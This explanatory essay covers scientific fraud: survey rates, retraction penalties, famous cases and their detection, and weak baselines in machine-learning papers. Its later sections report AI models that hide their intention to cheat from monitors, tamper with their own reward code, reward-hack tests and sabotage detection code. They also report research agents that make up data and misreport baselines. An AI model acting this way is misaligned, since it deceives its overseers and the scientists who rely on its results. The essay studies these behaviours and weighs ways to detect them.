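Scientists who have faked data have good reason to lie in a survey or ignore it, and most people invited to take these surveys didn't complete them. In the Netherlands, about 11% of the emailed invitations led to a completed questionnaire. The 21% in the table covers the eight institutions where the researchers could calculate a reliable response rate. Fanelli cites a survey of biomedical trainees in San Diego in which 4.9% said they had modified results, while 81% said they would cherry-pick, leave out or make up data if it got them funding or a publication.

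Many researchers also see nothing wrong with what they did. Psychologists who admitted a practice to John and colleagues usually thought it defensible, unless it was falsifying data. In Portugal, researchers who considered the practices less serious admitted to more of them, and these opinions predicted admissions better than age, seniority or number of publications. They may have used the practices because they thought them harmless, or decided they were harmless after using them.

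Other errors push the figures up. Several people may report the same colleague, and in one survey that Fanelli cites, 24% of the cases respondents had seen did not meet the US definition of misconduct. Randomised response can err in either direction if people misread or ignore the instructions. Still, the true share of scientists who have committed misconduct is probably above 2%, because guilty people have much more reason to deny it than innocent people have to confess. The Dutch figure may be so much higher because Dutch scientists cheat more than others, or because the method made them more candid.

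### Pressure and the fear of detection

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also found that an increase of one standard deviation in perceived pressure to publish went with 22% higher odds of admitting to frequent use of a questionable practice. Schneider and colleagues found that pressure was the strongest predictor of questionable practices among the features of the research system they measured.

The Dutch survey found no clear link between pressure and fabrication or falsification, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on questionable practices. Misconduct was more closely related to the perceived risk of detection. Researchers who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief that reviewers would notice bad practices had 38% lower odds of misconduct, but their rate of questionable practices was no different.

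This pattern would make sense if people who fake data weigh the risk of being caught, while people who consider a practice defensible don't worry about it. However, the survey measured beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who has faked data and got away with it will naturally conclude that reviewers miss things.

### What exposure costs

When someone exposes a serious problem in a paper, the journal may retract it (formally withdraw it from the scientific record). *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined what then happened to citations of the same authors' earlier, unretracted papers. If someone else had reported the problem, these papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations compared with similar papers, and 12.5% after five years or more. If the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers lost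 no citations. This may be partly because other scientists reward candour, but the errors that authors report may also be more innocent.

How much a retraction harms a scientist's reputation depends on the scientist's eminence and on whether the cause was misconduct or an honest mistake. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) followed 376 US medical faculty members who had papers retracted. These scientists' earlier papers lost about 10% of their citations on average, but the loss was almost 20% for eminent scientists whose retraction involved misconduct. Among scientists who had made honest mistakes, the eminent lost no more than the less distinguished.

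*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that researchers with a retraction stopped publishing earlier than similar researchers without one, especially if they were new to research or the retraction attracted wide attention. Of the researchers with a retraction who had stopped by 2020, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. The share among all researchers with a retraction is lower, because many were still publishing in 2020.

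Memon and colleagues found that authors who kept publishing after a retraction gained more new collaborators than similar authors did. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, found little lasting change in whom authors worked with after a retraction. The editors' association EASE, in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), reports that 3% to 4% of top-cited scientists have at least one retraction. Many of these authors did nothing wrong, since journals also retract papers for honest errors and usually do not say which author was at fault.

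Official sanctions can be heavier. For example, the US government can bar a scientist from federal research funding for years. But few people face such sanctions. Fanelli cites two estimates of the proportion of US scientists the government has confirmed as fraudulent, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

### Whether cheating pays

Deterrence theory treats cheating as a calculation. A person who cares only about the payoff will cheat if

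gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a scientist would earn a $50,000 bonus for a faked paper in a leading journal but lose $1 million in earnings if exposed. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, reports that scientists in China received payments of this size for papers in *Nature* or *Science*. About 1 in 10,000 scientists have a confirmed case of fraud, while 2% admit to misconduct, which suggests, as a crude estimate, that authorities catch about 1 in 200. The expected penalty is then $5,000, a tenth of the bonus. The chance of detection would have to exceed 5% to deter this scientist.

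The 1 in 200 figure is very rough, because the two rates cover different periods and somewhat different acts, and a cheat can lose a career without any official finding. But the true chance would have to be ten times higher to change the answer. Since most scientists apparently don't fake data, something else must restrain them. In the Dutch survey, researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms had lower odds of misconduct. People may also be deterred because they overestimate the chance of being caught.

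### What an agent stands to lose

An agent's gain from cheating is the reward it gets in training for work that looks successful. It could be much more likely than a person to be caught, because software can compare every paper it writes with its run log. Universities depend largely on colleagues to report misconduct, and in one survey that Fanelli cites, about 42% of suspected cases went unreported.

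The penalty is the difficult term to apply to an agent, because an agent has no career, salary or sense of shame. In training, developers can subtract reward whenever a check catches the agent cheating, and they can make the penalty as large as they like. But the agent can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by hiding it better, and training may reinforce both. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that they had penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to keep those intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to audit the finished model.

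They could also reduce the penalty when an agent reports its own failure, much as scientists who report their own errors seem to keep their citations. Removing the penalty entirely would be unwise, because it would teach agents that making up data is acceptable if they disclose it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents often made up missing data and openly said so.

Another possible penalty is to withdraw a model that cheats. The developer loses sales, so it has a reason to prevent cheating. The model learns nothing from being withdrawn unless the developer also uses the episode in training. If a model had learned to avoid being replaced, the threat of withdrawal would give it another reason to hide its mistakes.

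### Holding people responsible for agents' papers

The people who build and use agents do have money and reputations to lose. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent cannot be an author because it is not a moral agent and so cannot be held morally responsible. Most journals already bar AI systems from authorship. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals since 2023 to require authors to disclose their use of AI.

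Resnik and colleagues propose that scientists who use an agent should supervise it, disclose what it did and be responsible for the paper, even if the agent fabricated the data. They consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output, and US rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness. They acknowledge that such a case would be unprecedented and that universities do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's fraud, but they argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible.

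Ethicists call this a responsibility gap. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay warning that it could be especially serious in medicine, where fabricated information can harm patients.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI system cannot answer for a paper, but argues that scientific authorship does not require this of people either. One of his alternatives is to make authors responsible only for their own contributions. If journals adopted this rule for human authors, they would still have to decide who answers for the parts an agent produced.

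An agent may also do so much of the work that no person has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues respond that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start, though the agent would then save less labour than intended. They also suggest giving each agent a tracking number so that researchers can link errors to particular systems, which would give developers a reputation to protect.

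Making users liable works only if they can find an agent's errors with reasonable effort. This can be hard, since many of the unsupported numbers in agents' papers are real numbers copied from the wrong place. Liability may also deter users less if they can produce papers in bulk, because they can lose a career only once. Eisner reports bonuses of $1,000 for papers in a less selective journal. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected penalty for faking one such paper is $5,000, which is more than the bonus. But someone who uses an agent to fake 1,000 of them collects $1 million. Exposure is then almost certain, but the penalty is still $1 million, so any further faked papers bring a profit if the author can keep the bonuses.

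STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that limit each author to five submissions. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a bad paper can embarrass its authors even if the conference rejects it. Each submission must also include a video in which an author explains the work.

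Despite the rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, though there might have been even more without the limit. The video requirement suits a field whose papers are mainly proofs, because an author who can explain a proof probably understands why it works. It works less well in an experimental field, where an author could fluently explain an experiment that the agent never ran.

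## Case histories of scientific fraud

Investigators have pieced together how a few famous frauds began, how they grew and what ended them. Surveys lack this detail, though they suggest how many scientists cheat.

### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs who announced a series of breakthroughs in superconductivity and molecular electronics. At his most productive, he published a paper about every eight days. Other physicists could not reproduce his experiments. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, managers heard of problems with his work in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

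In spring 2002, physicists noticed that graphs in three of Jan Hendrik Schön's papers looked alike (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*). The graphs were supposed to show different experiments, but even their random noise matched. Separate measurements don't produce identical noise, so the graphs could not all be real.

Bell Labs appointed a committee, whose *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) upheld 16 of 24 allegations against Schön. He had reused whole datasets, single curves and parts of curves to represent different materials. In places he had plotted a mathematical function instead of measurements. He admitted many of the substitutions but said he had made them to show more convincingly what he had observed. The committee could not check this, because he had deleted almost all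 his raw data and no working device survived.

Schön's 20 coauthors were best placed to notice the fraud, but none had witnessed any of the most important results. The investigating committee cleared them all of misconduct. It found no accepted standard for how far coauthors must check one another's work. Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002, about four years after he started there.

### Diederik Stapel

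Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, began with small changes to his data. According to the encyclopedia article *Diederik Stapel*, he recalls in his memoir sitting alone in his office and changing "an unexpected 2 into a 4". He went on to invent whole experiments and gave the results to students and colleagues to analyse. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of three university committees that investigated the fraud, later reported that 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent, another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud, and 10 of his students' dissertations contained false data.

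Stapel's fraud lasted at least 15 years. Students, coauthors and reviewers could have asked why he collected the data himself and rarely kept it. Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reports that the committees blamed a "failure of criticism in a culture of poor science". Data that always fitted the theory didn't stand out in a field where people routinely dropped awkward results.

Three young researchers supervised by Diederik Stapel found irregularities in his published data and reported him in late August 2011, according to Scientific American. They took a considerable risk, since he was also their dean. Tilburg University suspended him within weeks.

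### Yoshitaka Fujii

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who studied drugs that prevent nausea after surgery, faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011, according to *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012). The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists investigated and judged 126 of them to be wholly invented. The society said it was as if someone "wrote a novel about a research idea" (Akst, *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*).

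Other anaesthetists had publicly questioned Fujii's results in 2000, but he kept publishing for another eleven years. One of them, Christian Apfel, also wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and to the Japanese society. Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012) reports that he received either no reply or a cursory one.

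John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, made the case hard to ignore in 2012 by examining the patients' reported ages, weights and other pre-treatment characteristics. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should differ slightly and by a predictable amount. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and each group has 50 patients, the groups' average ages will be within 0.2 years of each other in about 8% of trials. One such match is unremarkable, but ten in a row would occur by chance in only about one in 100 billion sets of ten trials.

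Carlisle later corrected a flaw in his method, and the number of Fujii's most extreme trials fell from 24 to 12. The conclusion held because, in the corrected analysis, 102 of 158 trials had patterns with a probability below 5%, when honest trials would have produced about eight.

The test is much weaker on single trials. Carlisle applied it to trials in eight journals and flagged those whose patterns had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring (Retraction Watch, 2017). It flagged only 8 of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted. It also flagged 82 of the 5,015 others. Some of those 82 may contain an innocent error or have allocated patients in an unusual way.

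False data are far easier to detect in individual patient records than in summary figures. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to his journal. He judged that 44% of the trials with a spreadsheet of individual patients contained false data, compared with 2% of those with only summary figures. Editors requested some of the spreadsheets because they already had doubts about the trial, which explains part of the gap. But spreadsheets also make it easy to spot copied rows of patients, which a table of averages hides.

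### The disputed Gino and Ariely data

Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School and Dan Ariely of Duke University both became famous for research on dishonesty. They and three coauthors reported in a 2012 paper that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top. A follow-up by the same authors in 2020 failed to find the effect. According to The Duke Chronicle (2021), coauthor Max Bazerman said that two of the five then favoured retracting the 2012 paper and three did not.

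In 2021, the blog Data Colada presented evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments, which Ariely had supervised at an insurance company. Anonymous researchers had uncovered most of the evidence, according to the blog's post *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write Data Colada, also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Ariely said that the insurer had collected and prepared the data. The journal retracted the paper.

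**Gino.** Also in 2021, the bloggers told Harvard that they suspected fraud in four of Gino's studies, including another experiment in the 2012 paper. A Harvard committee found her guilty of misconduct by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning it judged misconduct more likely than not (Byrne, *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino*, 2024). Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, which it is not known to have done to any other professor since the 1940s (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Harvard Revokes Tenure of Business School Professor Francesca Gino*, 2025).

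The clearest evidence concerns a 2020 study in which 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, and then rated how "dirty" a networking event made them feel. Harvard's investigators compared the data posted online with the file on the survey company's platform. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, counts 104 participants whose ratings differed. All the changes favoured the hypothesis, and the unaltered file did not show the predicted effect. The participants' written comments were unchanged, even where they no longer matched the ratings. One person who wrote that the event felt "dirty" had the highest rating on every item in the original file and the lowest in the posted data.

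Gino denies falsifying data. She suggested that someone with access to her account had altered the file on the survey platform, or that a research assistant had made honest errors. The Harvard Crimson reports that the committee found no evidence of a break-in. Simmons adds that an intruder would have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones. Gino was suing him when he wrote this, so he is not neutral, but the data are public and anyone can check his comparison.

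Harvard also accuses Gino of forging a file to clear herself. In October 2023, she announced that she had found the correct data for her experiment in the 2012 paper. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes what Harvard's forensic expert found. Excel had recorded that someone last saved the file in September 2023, but the laptop's file system dated it July 2010. Copying a file can make the file system's date later than Excel's but not earlier, so the expert concluded that somebody had backdated the file. The laptop's system log also showed that the file arrived from a USB drive in September 2023. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that neither she nor anyone acting for her backdated it.

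No court has decided who is right. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard, but stressed that he was not ruling on whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim. She also says that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' experts rejected (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's counterclaim over the disputed file is still pending.

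**Ariely.** A second Ariely paper, written with Klaus Wertenbroch in 2002, reported that people do better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they choose. The economists Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin published a failed replication in July 2026. The journal's editor did not consider that grounds for an investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). But Hyndman also had data files sent from Ariely's email account in 2006, which he had passed to Data Colada.

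In one experiment, 60 people had corrected errors in three documents. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, list several oddities in the data:

- Of the 20 people with a single final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who made the same number of corrections on all three documents. The twins' ID numbers were exactly ten apart.
- People who did well on one document did little better than others on the next, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.27. In the replication, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.90.
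- Only 12% of people's estimates of the time they had spent were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication.

They concluded that somebody had fabricated the data or severely tampered with them. The other main experiment also showed signs of tampering, apparently in an analysis added at the reviewers' request. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026, 24 years after publishing it.

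Both authors accept that the data are unreliable, but nobody has publicly established who changed them. Wertenbroch says he never had access to the data. Ariely had earlier told the replicators that the files might not be the actual data, although the files reproduce the paper's published averages. In *An Update* (2026), he writes that he cannot answer the questions from his records or memory.

### A paper about AI and scientific discovery

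In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper reporting that scientists at a large company's materials laboratory discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. Prominent economists praised the paper. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked two of them how the tool worked and how it had benefited the laboratory. They could not resolve his doubts and alerted MIT, which announced in May that it had no confidence in the data or the research. MIT cited privacy rules and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how the problem began or exactly what MIT found. The economists who praised the paper could have asked to see the data or speak to the company.

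### How the frauds came to light

| Case | Time before exposure | What gave it away | Who pursued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | About 4 years | Identical curves and noise | Colleagues and outside physicists |
| Stapel | At least 15 years | Irregular data | Three junior researchers |
| Fujii | 19 years, 12 of them after a public warning | Patient groups too alike | Other anaesthetists |
| Gino (denied) | 1 to 9 years after publication | Ratings that contradicted written answers | Data Colada |
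| Ariely and Wertenbroch (culprit unknown) | 24 years | Failed replication, then duplicated results | Two economists and Data Colada |
| Toner-Rodgers (evidence unpublished) | About 6 months | An implausible account of the laboratory | A computer scientist |

Ordinary peer review exposed none of these cases. Failed replications raised doubts about Schön's work and the deadlines paper, but people had to examine the figures or the data to show that the problem was more serious than chance.

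These frauds were all caught, so they may be the clumsiest. Schön reused his own curves, and Fujii published so many trials that tiny oddities added up. A scientist who faked one dataset, with a modest effect and realistic noise, might never appear in a table like this. Eisner points out that the easiest fraud is to run a real experiment and lie about which drug was used, because the data are real and examining them won't reveal the lie. The cases are therefore a better guide to how fraud is detected than to what typical fraud looks like.

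### Which methods of detection work on agents

Forensic statistics can expose data invented by an agent or a person, but many of the tests rely on people being bad at imitating chance. An agent can write a short program that draws fake patients from a realistic distribution. The groups will then differ just as real ones do, so Carlisle's test would not flag them.

An auditor would have to look for relationships that the program left out, such as the link between people's scores on similar documents. Identical noise in two experiments, as in Schön's data, could also reveal that an agent faked them, because programmers often start a random number generator from the same fixed number.

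Asking for raw data works better still, because an agent's files are easy to keep and an auditor can often rerun the code that supposedly produced them. A run log that records which settings produced each result would also catch the fraud Eisner describes, since the false label would not match the log. This matters because agents already attach real numbers to the wrong experiment. The dispute over Gino's file is another reason to keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Harvard's expert relied on records the laptop's operating system had made automatically, and could compare them with dates a user can change.

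Whistleblowing requires a witness. Stapel's students could report him because they worked with his data, while Schön's coauthors saw only finished results. An agent that works alone overnight has no colleagues. Developers could have a second agent watch the run, and it would have no career to lose by reporting misconduct. It would need access to the files and, unlike Apfel, a way to reach someone who will act. A copy of the first agent may make the same mistakes or excuse them.

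### When one kind of cheating leads to others

Stapel took years to go from altering one number to inventing dozens of studies, and he remembered each step. An agent normally starts a new run with no memory of the last one, so it can't get used to cheating in the same way. The closest equivalent occurs in training, where rewarded behaviour changes the model itself.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately induced such a slide from small offences to a large one in an AI model. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game by increasingly serious means, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had not been trained to. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

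A second Anthropic study, led by Monte MacDiarmid and published in November 2025, found a much larger effect. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as exiting the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, a form of specification gaming that the researchers call reward hacking.

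At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer agentic tasks.

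When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the spread came from what the model had learned cheating meant. A model that cheats when cheating is forbidden may learn to act like an untrustworthy character in general. The same remedy is unlikely to suit human researchers, who tend to do something more when they think it is acceptable.

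The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. The researchers supplied the tricks, chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, and measured misbehaviour mostly in artificial tests. They didn't test whether a model that cheats on code will also invent data or p-hack. The model's other misbehaviour also appeared as soon as it learned to cheat, whereas Stapel's misconduct grew in small steps over years.

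It is unclear how general such changes are, since later tests found growing reward-seeking in o3 but not in Olmo 3. But developers can check whether their own models change in this way by saving copies throughout training and giving each the same tests, a comparison Tilburg University could not make with Stapel.

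## Re-tests of machine-learning papers against properly tuned baselines

A paper can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct, because it may compare a new method with an old one that was badly set up. This problem is familiar in machine learning, where researchers usually get published by beating a baseline on a benchmark. Research agents learn from these papers, and developers often judge agents by the same kind of comparison.

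Most machine-learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that someone must choose before training starts. The learning rate, for example, controls how much a model changes at each step. Researchers tune a method by trying several values and keeping the ones that work best. A researcher who spends a month tuning her own method and runs the old one once, with its default settings, will probably get better results with hers, even if it is no better than the old one. Others can check by tuning both methods properly and comparing them again.

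### Search engines, recommendations, images and fluids

In 2009, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues asked in *Improvements that don't add up* whether a decade of published improvements had made search engines any better. Their companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Most reported gains, but scores on the standard test collections had not risen. Each new method beat its own baseline, but the baselines stayed weak. Even in 2008, many new results were below the median of ten years earlier. The lack of progress was hard to notice because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections.

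*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) found somewhat more progress than the 2009 charts had suggested. The charts mixed short queries with longer, more detailed ones, and on short queries alone, researchers had beaten the old records more than once on every collection. But the paper also tested six techniques for varying search results on 71 search systems, and found that a significant gain over a weak system did not predict a gain over a strong one. Some techniques made strong systems worse. An improvement over a weak baseline may therefore disappear entirely once the rest of the system is good. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) looked at results on another standard collection and again found no upward trend.

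Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, re-tested neural networks that recommend products, films or articles. They found 18 relevant papers from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned several simple, older methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each. Six of the seven neural networks were often beaten by these simple methods. On one dataset, a program that recommended the same popular items to everyone had the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural networks.

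Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper, because researchers often compared a new neural network only with earlier ones. If no one had compared those earlier networks with a well-tuned simple method, outperforming them was weak evidence of progress.

Copying old baseline scores has the same effect. In metric learning, a program learns to judge how similar two images are. Many papers in this field reported more than twice the accuracy of a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most authors had quoted old scores for this method instead of running it themselves. Some of the scores seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose version of the method used a tiny fraction of the available training information. In another widely cited paper, the new method ran on a stronger image network than the methods it was compared with.

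Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, 50 rounds of automated tuning and ten final runs. Methods from 2006 and 2019 then performed about equally well. On a set of bird photographs, the 2006 method most often picked a matching image first. On two other datasets, the best newer method scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the 2006 method.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research on programs that learn to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver, 60 had used a weak baseline. Many compared a fast, rough answer from the new program with a slow, precise one from the standard solver. Standard solvers also run faster at lower precision, so this comparison could show a large speedup even if the new program were no faster at equal precision.

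McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the standard solver outperformed the new program in seven. In one of the other three, the new program's speed advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. Another program, reported as 12 times faster than the standard solver, was at least 35 times slower.

They also found strong signs of selective reporting. Besides the 76 papers, they examined 60 others on a technique that specialists know is slower than standard solvers. The abstract compared speed with a standard solver in 80% of the 76 papers and 8% of the 60.

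### Language-model research since 2025

Re-tests have found similar faults in recent work on language models. LoRA is a popular way to adapt a language model by training a small number of added parameters, and researchers have proposed dozens of refinements to it. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that 46 of 64 papers on such refinements used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine refined versions and the original, the best scores were within 1% to 2% of one another.

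The best learning rate can differ tenfold between methods, so comparing them all at the same settings can create a false gain. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one refined version of LoRA scored 64% on a mathematics test at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 53%. But across the full range of learning rates, plain LoRA's best scores were higher than those of most refined versions.

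Part of the reported progress in optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Developers of new optimizers had reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a common recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast on small models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest ones tested.

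A software bug can weaken a baseline too. Developers usually train language models for reasoning in two stages, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Several research groups had reported better results from blending the stages. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. In some configurations, the bug silently discarded most of what the model should have learned from each batch of examples. The blended methods ran on other software, so the bug weakened only the two-stage baseline.

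Fixing this bug and a smaller one raised the average score after the first stage from 48.3 to 54.0. With reinforcement learning added, the standard recipe scored 57.0 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with a reported 53.2 for the best of five blended methods. On a different model, the standard recipe led by 22.2 points. One blended method still had the best average on tests outside mathematics.

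Another problem is that some benchmarks are small. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 ten times. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Other groups had trained versions of this model further with reinforcement learning. Most of these were not significantly better than the original, though DeepScaleR clearly was. Reinforcement learning did produce large gains in models that had not already learned to reason from worked examples. Training on worked examples held up best across the tests.

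*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In one, researchers trained a model with random rewards and reported that its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 64% before that training, so much of the reported gain might have come from learning to format answers correctly. However, a reader pointed out that Chandak and colleagues had not re-tested the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better evaluation. Their comparison therefore leaves the original claims poorly supported but doesn't refute them. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting findings of this kind to differences in how well the model already suits the task.

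Some gains remain in a fair comparison. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), reinforcement learning beat a tuned alternative that used the same problems by 8 to 11 points, averaged over three runs.

### The best of many runs

Even when methods are tuned equally, luck affects their scores, because training involves random choices that make two runs with identical settings end slightly differently. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points or less for a large model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one.

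Suppose a researcher makes a useless change to a method, runs the new version many times and reports the best score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the useless change will appear to beat an average baseline run by about 1.25 points. The table also shows the apparent gain for the standard deviation of 4.8 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME.

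| Runs of the useless change | Lead of the best run (standard deviation 0.5) | Lead of the best run (standard deviation 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 12 points |

A lead of 1.25 points is often enough to publish. Musgrave and colleagues note that many improvements in metric learning were in the low single digits and that most papers gave no margin of error. The useless change's average lead falls to zero if the baseline is also reported as the best of 100 runs, but it is still about half a point if the baseline is the best of only ten. Running the chosen version several more times and reporting the average of the new runs also removes the bias.

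Repeating a training run even a few times can change a paper's conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times and had to drop five conclusions already written down.

### Test data that leaks into training

A score can also be too high because information from the test data has reached the model during training, which researchers call leakage. For example, if one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease.

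The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan first compiled reports of leakage from 17 fields. Their latest count, in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, is about 650 papers in 30 fields. Most of the fields are medical, and they think this is because medical researchers check published work more carefully. They consider the count a vast underestimate, since researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. In political science, leakage was responsible for the results of several papers that appeared to predict the outbreak of civil war with well over 90% accuracy.

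Leakage also harms researchers who avoid it. Some told Kapoor and Narayanan that they could not publish sound work because their models didn't beat the best reported results, which leakage had inflated.

In metric learning, most researchers had no separate validation data. They checked accuracy on the test set throughout training and reported the best figure, much as research agents have used held-out data during development.

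### Why the baselines were weak

Re-tests can show that a baseline was weak, but they rarely show why. McGreivy and Hakim think that some machine-learning researchers don't know which solver a specialist would use, and that others make many small choices while hoping for a positive result. In the DeepSpeed case, the cause was an accidental bug.

Even honest mistakes can produce a consistent bias. Inventors look for a bug when their new method scores badly, but have little reason to look for one when the baseline does. Kapoor and Narayanan describe researchers who keep adjusting a model that performs poorly and believe one that performs well. The errors that reach publication will then mostly favour the new method.

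The re-tested papers also may not be typical. Researchers tend to re-test fields they already distrust, and to pick papers that are famous or easy to reproduce. A re-test that overturns well-known results probably attracts more attention than one that confirms them. Re-testers can also tune methods unevenly. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five blended methods, once each, and got lower scores than the original papers had reported, though their main comparison uses the higher, published scores. The figure of 79% of fluid papers with weak baselines comes from a search for every relevant paper, so it represents its field better than the other re-tests represent theirs, but it doesn't cover the rest of machine learning.

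### Whether agents will tune their baselines

Agents will probably repeat these faults if nobody controls the comparison. They learn from the same papers and, like human researchers, are rewarded for beating a baseline. An agent can also run a useless change 100 times overnight when each run is short. Agents have already misreported baseline results, and an under-tuned baseline would be harder for an auditor to notice than a misreported result.

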